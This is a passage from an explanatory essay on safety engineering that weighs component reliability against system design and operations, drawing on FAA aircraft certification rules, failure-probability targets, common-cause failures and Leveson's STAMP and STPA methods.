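# Is Safety a Property of Components or of Operations in Engineered Systems?

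## What the question means, and how an aircraft is approved to fly

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents in systems that people design and run, such as aircraft, missiles, chemical plants and hospitals. Since the 1950s, they have disagreed about whether safety is a property of a system's parts, its design, or the way people use it. The answer determines what a regulator inspects and whom it licenses. Much of the evidence comes from civil aviation, because regulators there issue separate approvals for equipment, designs, individual aircraft and airlines, and publish the rules for each.

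Suppose a US airline flies one type of airliner on two routes, one between coastal airports on flat ground and the other to Kathmandu, in a valley among high mountains. Even if the airline uses the same aircraft for both, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, treats the flights differently. *N 8900.304* (2015), an FAA notice to its inspectors, added Kathmandu to the list of airports for which a captain needs a special qualification. *§ 121.445 Pilot in command airport qualification*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, allows the FAA to require this qualification because of an airport's terrain, obstructions, or complicated approach and departure procedures. *§ 121.443 Pilot in command qualification*, also in the eCFR, requires the airline to give the captain current information about the areas the flight will cross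 on every route.

Someone has to examine the aircraft, its maintenance and its crew before calling the coastal flight safe. For the Kathmandu flight, someone has to examine all three again with the mountains in mind, checking whether this captain knows the approach and whether this aircraft can climb clear of the terrain after losing an engine. An inspector who looked only at the aircraft would have to reach the same conclusion about both flights.

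### The terms

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as a death, an injury or the destruction of an aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. An airliner in cloud, below the height of the surrounding peaks and off its planned track, is in a hazardous state even if the crew notice in time and nobody is harmed. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a central figure in the dispute, uses both words this way in *Safety-III*. She defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, and notes that some fields and countries define it instead as an acceptable risk of a particular loss.

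A component is a part considered separately from the whole, such as a valve, a flight computer or a piece of software. A system is a combination of components that together perform a useful function, and Leveson counts people among the components. Including the crew makes a misread chart a fault within the system, whereas it would be misuse of a sound machine if the system were only the aircraft.

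An operation is the use of a system for a given task, in a given place, by given people under given rules. The flights to the coast and to Kathmandu are two operations of one type of aircraft. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or in a factory. In the care home it moves among frail people who may step into its path, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

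A component fails when it stops performing its specified function. Reliability is the probability that something performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. Neither definition involves harm. A passenger's reading lamp can burn out without putting anyone in danger, and everyone on board an airliner can be in danger as it descends through cloud towards a ridge, even if every component is working as specified.

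Leveson makes the same point with a gun. Firing a reliable gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is safe. Firing it in a crowded shopping mall is not, though the gun is just as reliable. She concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. That goes slightly too far, since a reliability figure holds only for stated conditions, and sand may jam a gun. But those conditions are the ones that affect the mechanism, such as heat, dust and wear, and they don't include whether a crowd is present.

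### The layers of approval

The US government had no formal role in civil aircraft safety until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The government certified its first aircraft, an open-cockpit biplane called the Airster, in March 1927, according to *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, the National Academies' 1998 account of the FAA's work. The present system has several layers, and at each one the FAA relies on some things it does not examine at that layer.

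The smallest thing the FAA approves is an "article", its word for a material, part, component, process or appliance, such as an altimeter. For many kinds of article, the FAA publishes a minimum performance standard called a Technical Standard Order (TSO). Before it grants a manufacturer a TSO authorisation, the FAA must find that the design meets the standard and that the manufacturer's quality system will produce every unit to that design. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, the article meets the standard "independent of the article's intended installation", and the authorisation does not give anyone permission to install or use it. Manufacturers can also do without a TSO authorisation, for instance by having the altimeter approved along with the aircraft.

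Installation therefore needs its own approval, since an altimeter that meets its standard may still be wrong for a particular cockpit. Under the FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2017), whoever approves the installation must review the performance criteria in the TSO and the manufacturer's installation instructions, and judge whether they are adequate for that aircraft's airworthiness requirements. The approver can rely on the authorisation to establish that the altimeter meets its standard, but not that the standard is sufficient for the aircraft.

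The type certificate covers the design of a whole aircraft, engine or propeller. Under the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the applicant submits test reports, calculations and the type design, which consists of the drawings and specifications, the materials and processes that determine structural strength, and the mandatory limits on maintenance. The FAA must then find that the design meets the applicable requirements, which include limits on the probability of dangerous failures, or that other factors make up for any requirement it misses. If a design is so novel that the existing rules do not fit it, the FAA writes special conditions. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This is a judgement about the whole aircraft, so meeting each requirement is not enough to establish it.

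Type certification takes some facts about use into account. A type certificate includes the aircraft's operating limitations, under *14 C.F.R. § 21.41*, so the FAA approves the design for flight within those limits. The FAA assumes that the factory will build the aircraft to the drawings, mechanics will maintain it and pilots will respect the limits. The certificate does not specify what the aircraft will be used for. The National Academies point out that a design certified in the "transport category" may or may not be meant for airline service, because the operating rules are in other parts of the code.

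Each aircraft built to the design then needs an airworthiness certificate. Under the eCFR's *Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates*, the aircraft must conform to the type design and be in condition for safe operation. The FAA does not review the design again. If a new aircraft comes from a factory that holds a production certificate, the owner need not show anything further, because the FAA has already examined the factory's quality controls, although it may still inspect the aircraft. A standard certificate transfers with the aircraft to a new owner. It stays in force only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules, so an aircraft can lose its approval through neglect even if its design has not changed.

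When the FAA considers an application for an operator's certificate, it treats the soundness of the type design as settled and assesses the organisation that will fly the aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Part 119—Certification*, it must find that the applicant is properly equipped and "able to conduct a safe operation". It may refuse an applicant whose key managers contributed to the revocation of another operator's certificate. A prospective airline must carry out proving tests under the operating and maintenance rules that would apply if it already held the certificate. It must also run a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards in its own work.

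The certificate comes with operations specifications, which tie the approval to particular uses. For a scheduled airline, the eCFR's *§ 119.49 Contents of operations specifications* requires these to list each authorised aircraft by registration and serial number, each regular and alternate airport, the permitted routes and areas, any limits at particular airports, and the intervals for overhaul and inspection. The airline may not use an unlisted aircraft or airport. So before the airline with the coastal route can add Kathmandu to its timetable, it needs authority for the area and the airport, and a captain with the special qualification, however good its aircraft are.

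Information also travels back from service to design. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in aircraft already flying, it issues an airworthiness directive, which may order a modification, an inspection or a new operating limit. The National Academies describe these directives as, in effect, required changes to designs that the FAA has already certified. The agency issued 341 of them in fiscal year 1997. That record is hard to reconcile with a remark that the aviation safety pioneer C. O. Miller attributed to an FAA administrator. When an interviewer asked about the DC-10's baggage door, which had failed over Windsor, Ontario, and then again in a fatal accident near Paris, the administrator replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it." The US Supreme Court took a more modest view of certification in 1984. It held that the FAA has a duty to promote safety, "not to ensure it", and that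 the agency polices compliance by manufacturers and operators, who have the duty to make aircraft conform to the rules.

### How system safety began

Civil aviation improved largely through what engineers call fly-fix-fly, in which investigators find the cause of an accident, designers remove it, and regulators write the lesson into the rules. The method works well where designs change slowly. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces a different approach, system safety, to American military programmes where designs changed fast and a single accident could be intolerable.

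The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. Investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Many flight engineers in industry thought this explanation was too simple and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, just as they built in performance and structural strength. Miller's paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar in 1954 may have been the first to use the term "system safety".

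Pilot error could not explain accidents with ballistic missiles, which had no pilots. On the early Atlas and Titan programmes, nobody was specifically responsible for safety. Each designer, manager and engineer was supposed to look after it, and problems where their work met went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet entering service. In one silo, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower it, still full of fuel, after an exercise. The drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped. At another silo, managers continued a test against the safety engineer's advice although oxygen had built up to dangerous levels, and a fire destroyed the missile. In a third accident, a single failure in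 a hydraulic system brought down a 120-ton door and killed five people.

Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole weapon and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. Minuteman was the first weapon whose contract included a formal system safety programme, and the Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962. The Department of Defense issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. NASA had concentrated on the safety of industrial workers until a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967. It then hired Jerome Lederer, who had run the Flight Safety Foundation's seminars, and he set up a programme modelled largely on the military ones.

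Leveson presents system safety as a discipline that dealt with whole systems and looked beyond failures. She also argues one side of the dispute whose history she tells, and early practice was more mixed than those principles suggest. One of the discipline's best-known tools, the fault tree, came out of programmes such as Minuteman and shows how failures of individual parts could combine to cause a hazard. McDermid and colleagues likewise describe the first safety engineering methods as focused on failure. No single explanation covers the Atlas accidents either. The counterweights were a design fault, the oxygen fire followed a decision made during operation, and the door fell because a component failed.

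Engineers have drawn three different conclusions from experience of this kind. Some hold that safety comes from making each part reliable enough that a dangerous combination of failures is extremely improbable. Others, including Leveson, hold that safety emerges from the way the parts interact, so engineers must design it into the whole system. A third group, whose best-known member is the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, holds that people and organisations produce safety during operation by adjusting their work to conditions the designers did not foresee.

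## The view that safe systems are built from reliable parts

The main attraction of treating safety as a property of components is that engineers can test a part, count its failures and improve it. Suppose a manufacturer runs 1,000 pumps for 1,000 hours each and ten fail. It can estimate the failure rate, about 1 in 100,000 per hour, and take the broken pumps apart. If most have the same worn seal, it can change the seal and repeat the test. Nobody can test whole airliners this way, and good design and good airmanship are even harder to quantify.

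In *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*, a presentation from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon (2023) starts the history in 1908, when a propeller failed on a Wright Flyer. The fragments damaged the structure and the flight controls, and the crash injured Orville Wright and killed Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The obvious remedy was to make better parts, but no part is perfect. Piston engines in particular kept failing "with distressing frequency", so designers fitted more engines than an aircraft needed to stay in the air.

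This approach has worked very well. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list thread for safety engineers, recalls the structural failures that broke up the early Comet jets. Engineers worked hard after the Second World War to prevent single failures of that kind, and wings no longer come off commercial aircraft. Twin-engine airliners now make long flights over water, which Graydon attributes to a cautious build-up of experience with turbines. Those flights make sense only if each engine is so reliable that losing both is very unlikely.

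### Assuming that parts will fail

Regulators have turned this experience into a principle called fail-safe design. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way for the manufacturer of a large airliner to apply it. The designer must assume that any single element or connection will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The designer then considers the effects of further failures on the same flight, including undetected ones. The manufacturer may disregard a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it would not occur, but may not use a probability calculation to argue this.

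The circular lists eleven techniques for making a design fail-safe and warns that one alone is seldom enough. Only two, designed integrity and proven reliability, are simply about parts that rarely fail. Several others concern how the designer arranges the parts: backups, separation between systems so that one failure doesn't cause another, and structures that direct a failure along a harmless path. The rest include warnings and procedures for the crew, ways for mechanics to check a part's condition, and tolerance of foreseeable human error. So even at its starting point, the method relies on more than reliable parts.

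The rule behind the circular is 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers equipment and systems on large airliners. It ties the permitted frequency of a failure condition, meaning an effect that failures or errors have on the aircraft or on people, to how bad that effect would be. The FAA attaches approximate figures to the rule's wording:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Approximate upper limit per flight hour |
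| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

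"Hazardous" in this table is a grade of severity, narrower than the general term "hazard". The figure for minor conditions is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to show that they meet it. A catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is.

Engineers look for these conditions from both ends. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the parts. The engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the system and then on the aircraft. A hydraulic valve, for example, might stick open, stick shut or leak, with a different effect each time. Modern electronics have too many parts for this to be practical, so engineers analyse blocks of circuitry by function and compensate with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of a block produces the condition they are worried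 about. Engineers also tend to list only the most common ways a part fails, and a rarer one can defeat the design. The FAA's example is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a signal that a monitor is supposed to watch, which can stop the monitor from catching the fault.

An engineer builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with a failure condition called the top event, such as the loss of all braking on an aircraft, and working out what could cause it. If any one of several events would be enough, they join at an OR gate, and their probabilities roughly add when they are small. If all of the events have to happen together, they join at an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent. The engineer continues down to failures whose rates are known. The smallest sets of these failures that can cause the top event are called minimal cut sets, and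 a cut set with only one member is a single failure that can cause the top event by itself.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure for catastrophic conditions goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA's account, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. A new aircraft should do no worse than that, so all its system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions caused by its systems, and gave each an equal share:

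1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The first two numbers are rough readings of accident history. The requirement that a new aircraft be no worse than the old ones is a policy choice, since a regulator could have asked for a tenfold improvement. The number 100 and the equal shares are conventions. In the same mailing-list thread, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Daniels (2024) quotes the European version of the derivation, whose writers acknowledge that they assumed the 100 conditions "arbitrarily". They did so because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. With a fixed share for each condition, the brake team can finish its analysis without waiting for the rudder team.

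This leaves the total risk uncertain. An aircraft with 20 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would use a fifth of the overall allowance, and one with 300 would use three times the allowance. Britain's military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, says in *Design Safety Targets* that the assumption of 100 conditions may not suit every military aircraft. It expects fewer on simple drones and more on increasingly complex designs. Its own benchmarks for a single catastrophic condition range from 1 in a billion for aircraft derived from large civil airliners to as much as 1 in a million for smaller certified drones, with several classes of military aircraft at 1 in 100 million.

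Fleets are also now larger than the original reasoning assumed. Ladkin quotes *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye, which applied the overall allowance of one event in 10 million hours to a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year. At that rate, the fleet would have a catastrophic system failure about once in 30 years, which Lloyd and Tye thought close to "virtually never". Ladkin counted 1,115 Boeing 787s in service in 2024. If a fleet of that size flew the same 3,000 hours per aircraft and failed at the maximum allowed rate, it would have such a failure about every three years.

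The FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations, so that arithmetic is less damaging than it would be to a forecast. It has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. The wording of the rule is also stricter than the number. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type, and the FAA won't accept a calculated one in a billion if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The number is therefore best defended as a useful discipline for designers, which leaves open whether anyone could confirm such a rate by testing.

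The derivation also shows how much the method leaves out. If system failures caused a tenth of severe accidents, perfect systems would not have prevented the other nine-tenths. A supporter can reply that the method was only meant to control the tenth caused by system failures, and that it has done so.

### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose that losing some function would be catastrophic, and that the aircraft has two channels for it, either of which is enough. Each channel fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, like the pump. For a failure rate λ and a flight of t hours, the probability that a channel fails during the flight is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. On a one-hour flight that is 1 in 100,000. The fault tree has the loss of the function at the top, an AND gate below it, and the failure of each channel below that. If the channels fail independently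 and both are working at take-off, the probability of losing both is:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

This is ten times better than the target, and it uses parts that a manufacturer can afford to build and test. The strongest argument for this approach is that redundancy lets engineers reach the extreme reliability they need with parts whose modest reliability they can measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels together, such as a fire in the bay they share. The tree then needs an OR gate at the top, because the function is lost either when the two channels fail separately or when the shared cause occurs. The shared cause has a probability of 1% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million. Separate failures add only about 1 in 10 billion, so the total is about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the target.

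Better parts don't help much. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable but 1% of its failures are still shared, the chance that both channels fail is about 1 in 100 million, still ten times the target. Adding a third channel exposed to the same fire changes almost nothing. To meet the target with the original parts, the designer would have to ensure that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 failures are shared. Testing each channel separately could not establish this, because the shared fraction depends on where the channels sit, what supplies their power and who maintains them.

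Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it has happened in service. Graydon cites United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, when debris from an engine disabled three redundant hydraulic systems, and China Airlines flight 202 in 2020, when a rudder oscillation at touchdown made all three pairs of flight computers fail. The FAA lists many other possible causes, including leaking fluid, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

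The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so the fire in the shared bay would be unacceptable even if its probability were acceptably low. Manufacturers look for shared causes of failure with three kinds of study. In a zonal analysis, they go through the aircraft area by area, checking what sits next to what and what a mechanic might damage while working there. In a particular risk analysis, they take one outside event, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, and trace everything it could affect. In a common mode analysis, they test whether the failures combined at each AND gate are independent, including whether both channels could contain the same design error.

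The rule forbids a catastrophe from a single failure, and Graydon reports that engineers are sharply divided over whether it also forbids one from a single error. Two identical computers running the same software would share any mistake in it. Some engineers conclude that the two channels need dissimilar designs, while others insist that dissimilarity is not always required or even helpful. Much of the relevant experience is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

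### Software without a failure rate

A method that counts failures is hard to apply to software. Pumps wear out at different times, but software doesn't wear out, and every copy of a program fails in the same way when given the same inputs. *Design Safety Targets* says that software cannot be given a predicted failure probability, and the British regulator sets qualitative targets for it instead.

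Exhaustive testing could replace the missing number for a simple system. For a complex one, the FAA says, engineers may be unable to determine every state the system can enter, or may need more tests than they can carry out. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a set of planned checks on how engineers specify, build and verify a system. The main industry guidelines, SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), cover the aircraft and its systems, and a companion document, DO-178, covers software.

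How strict the checks must be depends on the severity of a failure's effects, which engineers judge for the whole aircraft. They begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the aircraft's functions, identify how each could be lost or go wrong, and classify the effects. In one of Graydon's examples, losing the ability to slow down on the ground is classified as catastrophic if it happens during take-off, even if the crew is aware of it. These classifications determine the development assurance level of the software that performs each function. Under DO-178, the levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

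The complexity of the code matters less than the effects of its failures. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground. The software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. Engineers can consider how each of these would affect a flight without reading the code. The same program could therefore need a different level on another aircraft, where a backup does the same job or the crew depends on the program more. This is one difficulty with certifying a part by itself.

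A development assurance level indicates how hard engineers looked for mistakes in software, not how likely the software is to fail. The link between that effort and the safety of the result rests on experience, which has been encouraging so far. Graydon says that "planes aren't falling out of the sky over misplaced semicolons". But she adds that in accidents software has usually done what its specification required, and that when the specification was wrong, the mistake often concerned how to handle faults. On one Boeing 777, the fault-management logic put an accelerometer known to be faulty back into service. The FAA expects manufacturers to check that requirements are complete and correct, but engineers can only check for situations that someone has thought of.

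### Crews and mechanics in the calculation

The legal text makes it hard to describe current practice as a pure component view. Section 25.1309, as revised by the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), applies to any equipment or system "as installed on the airplane". It requires manufacturers to evaluate systems "separately and in relation to other systems", so a certificate for the pump alone cannot satisfy it.

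The chance of losing a function also depends on maintenance. In the two-channel example, both channels were working at take-off. Suppose instead that one is a standby, that the crew gets no warning if it fails, and that mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the probability that it has already failed is about 1 in 100, so the chance of losing the function in the next hour is about 1 in 10 million. That is a thousand times higher than in the original example, although both parts are as reliable as before. With an active channel that fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the probability that the standby has already failed can be no more than 1 in 10,000 under the FAA's arithmetic, so mechanics would have to check it every ten hours.

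Engineers call such an undetected failure latent. The FAA revised the rule in 2024 partly because latent failures had contributed to accidents and incidents, and because its earlier regulations allowed it to certify an aircraft in which one latent failure and one further failure could be catastrophic. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise limit how long they can go undetected. Where two failures could together cause a catastrophe and either could stay latent for more than one flight, manufacturers must meet two limits in addition to keeping the combined probability low. For each active failure, the combined probability of the latent failures that could pair with it must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once a latent failure is present, the risk of catastrophe from whatever could fail next must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour.

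A worked example in the FAA's circular pairs two failures. The first is hidden, occurs at a rate of 4 per million hours and is checked for every 1,000 hours, which gives it a probability of 4 in 1,000. The second has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million on a flight of two and a half hours. The product is one in a billion, but the design still doesn't comply because the hidden failure is too likely. The extra limits make sense because an average can hide a few very dangerous flights. An aircraft that takes off with a failed backup is one failure away from disaster for the whole flight, however rarely that happens across the fleet.

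Where compliance depends on an inspection, the manufacturer must make that inspection a mandatory maintenance task, so the probability holds only if airlines do it on time. The calculation also assumes a flight of the fleet's expected average duration and profile. The FAA warns that this can mislead, since a slow fluid leak that is harmless on an average-length flight may become critical on a longer one. Some circumstances vary too much for any calculation. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios for an emergency evacuation, so it exempts certain evacuation equipment from Section 25.1309's probability requirements and asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

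The largest assumption is that pilots will respond correctly. If a failure is survivable only when they do, the manufacturer must verify that the aircraft will warn them, that they will recognise the warning, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It does this by consulting pilots and human factors specialists, and sometimes by running simulator or flight tests. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. So once the specialists agree that the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly, without including a failure rate as it does for a pump in the same fault tree.

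An error in that judgement would not show up in any part's failure rate. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents raised this problem, and Congress afterwards instructed the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times. The 2024 circular carries out that instruction. Under the circular, manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew does not recognise a failure or respond in the time available, and change the task or the system where necessary.

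## The view that safety belongs to the design of the whole system

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traces her interest in safety to her first week on a computer science faculty, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called to ask about a "software safety" problem on a torpedo project. By about 2000, she had spent twenty years watching engineers struggle to apply old techniques, such as fault trees and failure modes analysis, to systems full of software. She could see little effect on accidents, despite their hard work. She decided that the methods' underlying assumptions were wrong, especially the assumption that there will be no accident if nothing fails. She argues instead that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

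Leveson's main example of why it isn't sufficient is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Sensors on its landing legs produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, which was normal for those sensors. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The software requirements did not mention the spurious signals, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. Engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required, so Leveson calls the crash a component interaction accident rather than a component failure accident.

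She argues that reliability isn't necessary for safety either, if a system fails into a harmless state. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable by definition, but some have prevented accidents by doing so. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, however, contributed to an accident by following their training. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher.

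Leveson's example of the gun in the desert and the shopping mall also separates reliability from safety, though she concedes in a footnote in the book that heat or magnetic interference can change a part's reliability. She argues that an engineer can still define and measure a valve's basic reliability on a test bench, but that its safety is undefined until someone specifies the plant it will go into.

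### What taking a system apart assumes

Engineers have good reason to study parts separately. They can find the weight of a complicated object, for example, by weighing its pieces and adding up the results. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four conditions under which this kind of reasoning works: the parts operate independently, each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect influences, and interactions can be examined two at a time and the results combined.

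One of their examples breaks two of these conditions. A flight simulator at a university in Graz had the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but the pedals kept breaking in the simulator and not in the aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly, and the pilot feels it. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. The better remedy was to change the software so that pilots got the feedback they expected, but anyone who studied the pedals alone might have ordered stronger ones.

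Another example, from the US Navy, shows why looking at components in pairs may not be enough. On a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The danger came from the combination of the pilot's command, the antenna, the substitution rule and the live missile.

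Older methods could find the problems in some of the handbook's examples. In 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on Boeing 787s malfunctioned within two weeks, although the battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had valves to direct smoke out of the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them. This is a common-cause failure, which the studies described in the last section are meant to find.

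Leveson argues more broadly that engineered systems fall between two kinds of system that science handles well. Some systems are simple enough to analyze one part at a time. Others, such as a gas, have so many similar and randomly moving parts that averages describe them accurately. A modern airliner has too many interactions to analyze part by part, and it is too structured for averages to describe it well. Its software doesn't fail at random, so averaging over many flights won't cancel out a mistake in the software's requirements.

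She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact, so examining each part alone cannot reveal it. An apple's shape is emergent in this sense, because it has no meaning in a description of a single cell.

However, "emergent" may mean only "relational". Whether a key fits a lock depends on both, and a locksmith can work it out by measuring them. If safety is like this, an engineer could derive it from full descriptions of the valve, the plant and the surroundings, and analysis by parts would go wrong only when it left out a relation that mattered. Leveson sometimes describes emergent properties as irreducible, but she also says that they derive from the relationships between parts, and that the apple's shape can eventually be explained in terms of its cells. The reliability of two redundant channels is also relational, since it depends on whether they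 share a bay that might catch fire.

The modest reading is enough to show that tests on a valve cannot establish that a plant is safe. It does not rule out fault trees, because a fault tree also describes relations between parts. To rule them out, Leveson needs the practical claim that systems full of software have so many relations that engineers who start from failures will miss important ones. The modest reading fits her reply in her 2026 paper, *Safety-III*, where she says that systems theory is meant to augment analysis by parts and that engineers still need to understand how each part behaves.

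### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's alternative to the chain of failures is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In this model, losses result from inadequate control over the system's behaviour. Designers start with safety constraints, which are limits the system must stay within while it does its job. For example, one constraint on a chemical plant is that it must not release toxic material. A plant that meets its production target every day while polluting the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

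In STAMP, a controller must enforce each constraint. The controller may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, feedback about the process, and a model of it. The process model represents the current state of the process and how actions will change it. In software the model may be a few stored values, while a pilot's model is a mental picture.

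Many accidents happen when an operator's model of the system is wrong. In 1987, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge believing that the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light to give him that feedback. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and the officer who should have checked had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, as was common practice. The ferry flooded and capsized, and 193 people died.

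Controllers form a hierarchy where each level constrains the one below and receives feedback from it. In aviation, the FAA sets rules for manufacturers and airlines, an airline sets procedures for its crews, and a crew commands the automation, which moves the control surfaces. Incident reports and flight data go back up the hierarchy. A constraint can fail at any level because an order was wrong or came too late, or because nobody reported that conditions had changed.

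Leveson applies the model to a hospital where a nurse did not give a patient a drug needed before surgery. The operation was new to the hospital, earlier operations had not required the drug, and nobody had told the nurse that this one did. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, the electronic record did not show who was responsible, and each person thought someone else was giving it. An investigator looking for a root cause could have stopped with the nurse and missed these conditions. The hospital investigated with Leveson's methods only after the third such case. Her remedies concern procedures, communication and the assignment of responsibility.

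The model is so broad that it is hard to refute with any single accident. Leveson counts redundancy, maintenance, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as forms of control, so almost any accident can be described afterwards as a failure of control. A more useful test is whether analysts who use STAMP can find dangers before an accident, which is the purpose of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method built on the model.

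### STPA on a landing aircraft

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to help slow an airliner after touchdown. Opening them in flight is dangerous, so software keeps them shut until there is evidence that the aircraft has landed. A simplified analysis of this logic and the wheel brakes illustrates the four steps of STPA.

Analysts first define the losses and hazards. The losses here are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. The handbook lists leaving the runway as a hazard. An aviation example published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, adds having too little thrust to maintain controlled flight. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, so the aircraft must stay on the runway and keep enough thrust for controlled flight. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard at this stage, because it is only one possible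 cause and would direct attention to broken parts.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The crew can press the brakes and select reverse thrust. The landing software permits or blocks that selection based on the measured load on the landing gear and speed of the wheels. The crew can feel the aircraft slow down and see the state of the reversers on a display. The crew and the software are therefore two controllers, each with its own model of whether the aircraft is on the ground.

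In the third step, analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA*, gives four types of unsafe control action, which might look like this for the landing:

| Type | Crew and wheel brakes | Software and reverse thrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A necessary command is missing | The crew does not brake after touchdown on a short runway | The software does not permit reverse thrust after the aircraft has landed |
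| A command is unsafe in the circumstances | The crew holds the brakes on before the wheels touch the ground | The software permits reverse thrust in flight |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew brakes with too little runway left | The software permits reverse thrust with too little runway left |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The crew releases the brakes while the aircraft is still too fast | The software holds the reversers open as the crew abandons the landing and takes off again |

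Each entry names the controller, the command and the circumstances, which matter because few commands are unsafe in every situation. In a chemical reactor example published by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the unsafe action is the computer closing a water valve while the catalyst valve is open.

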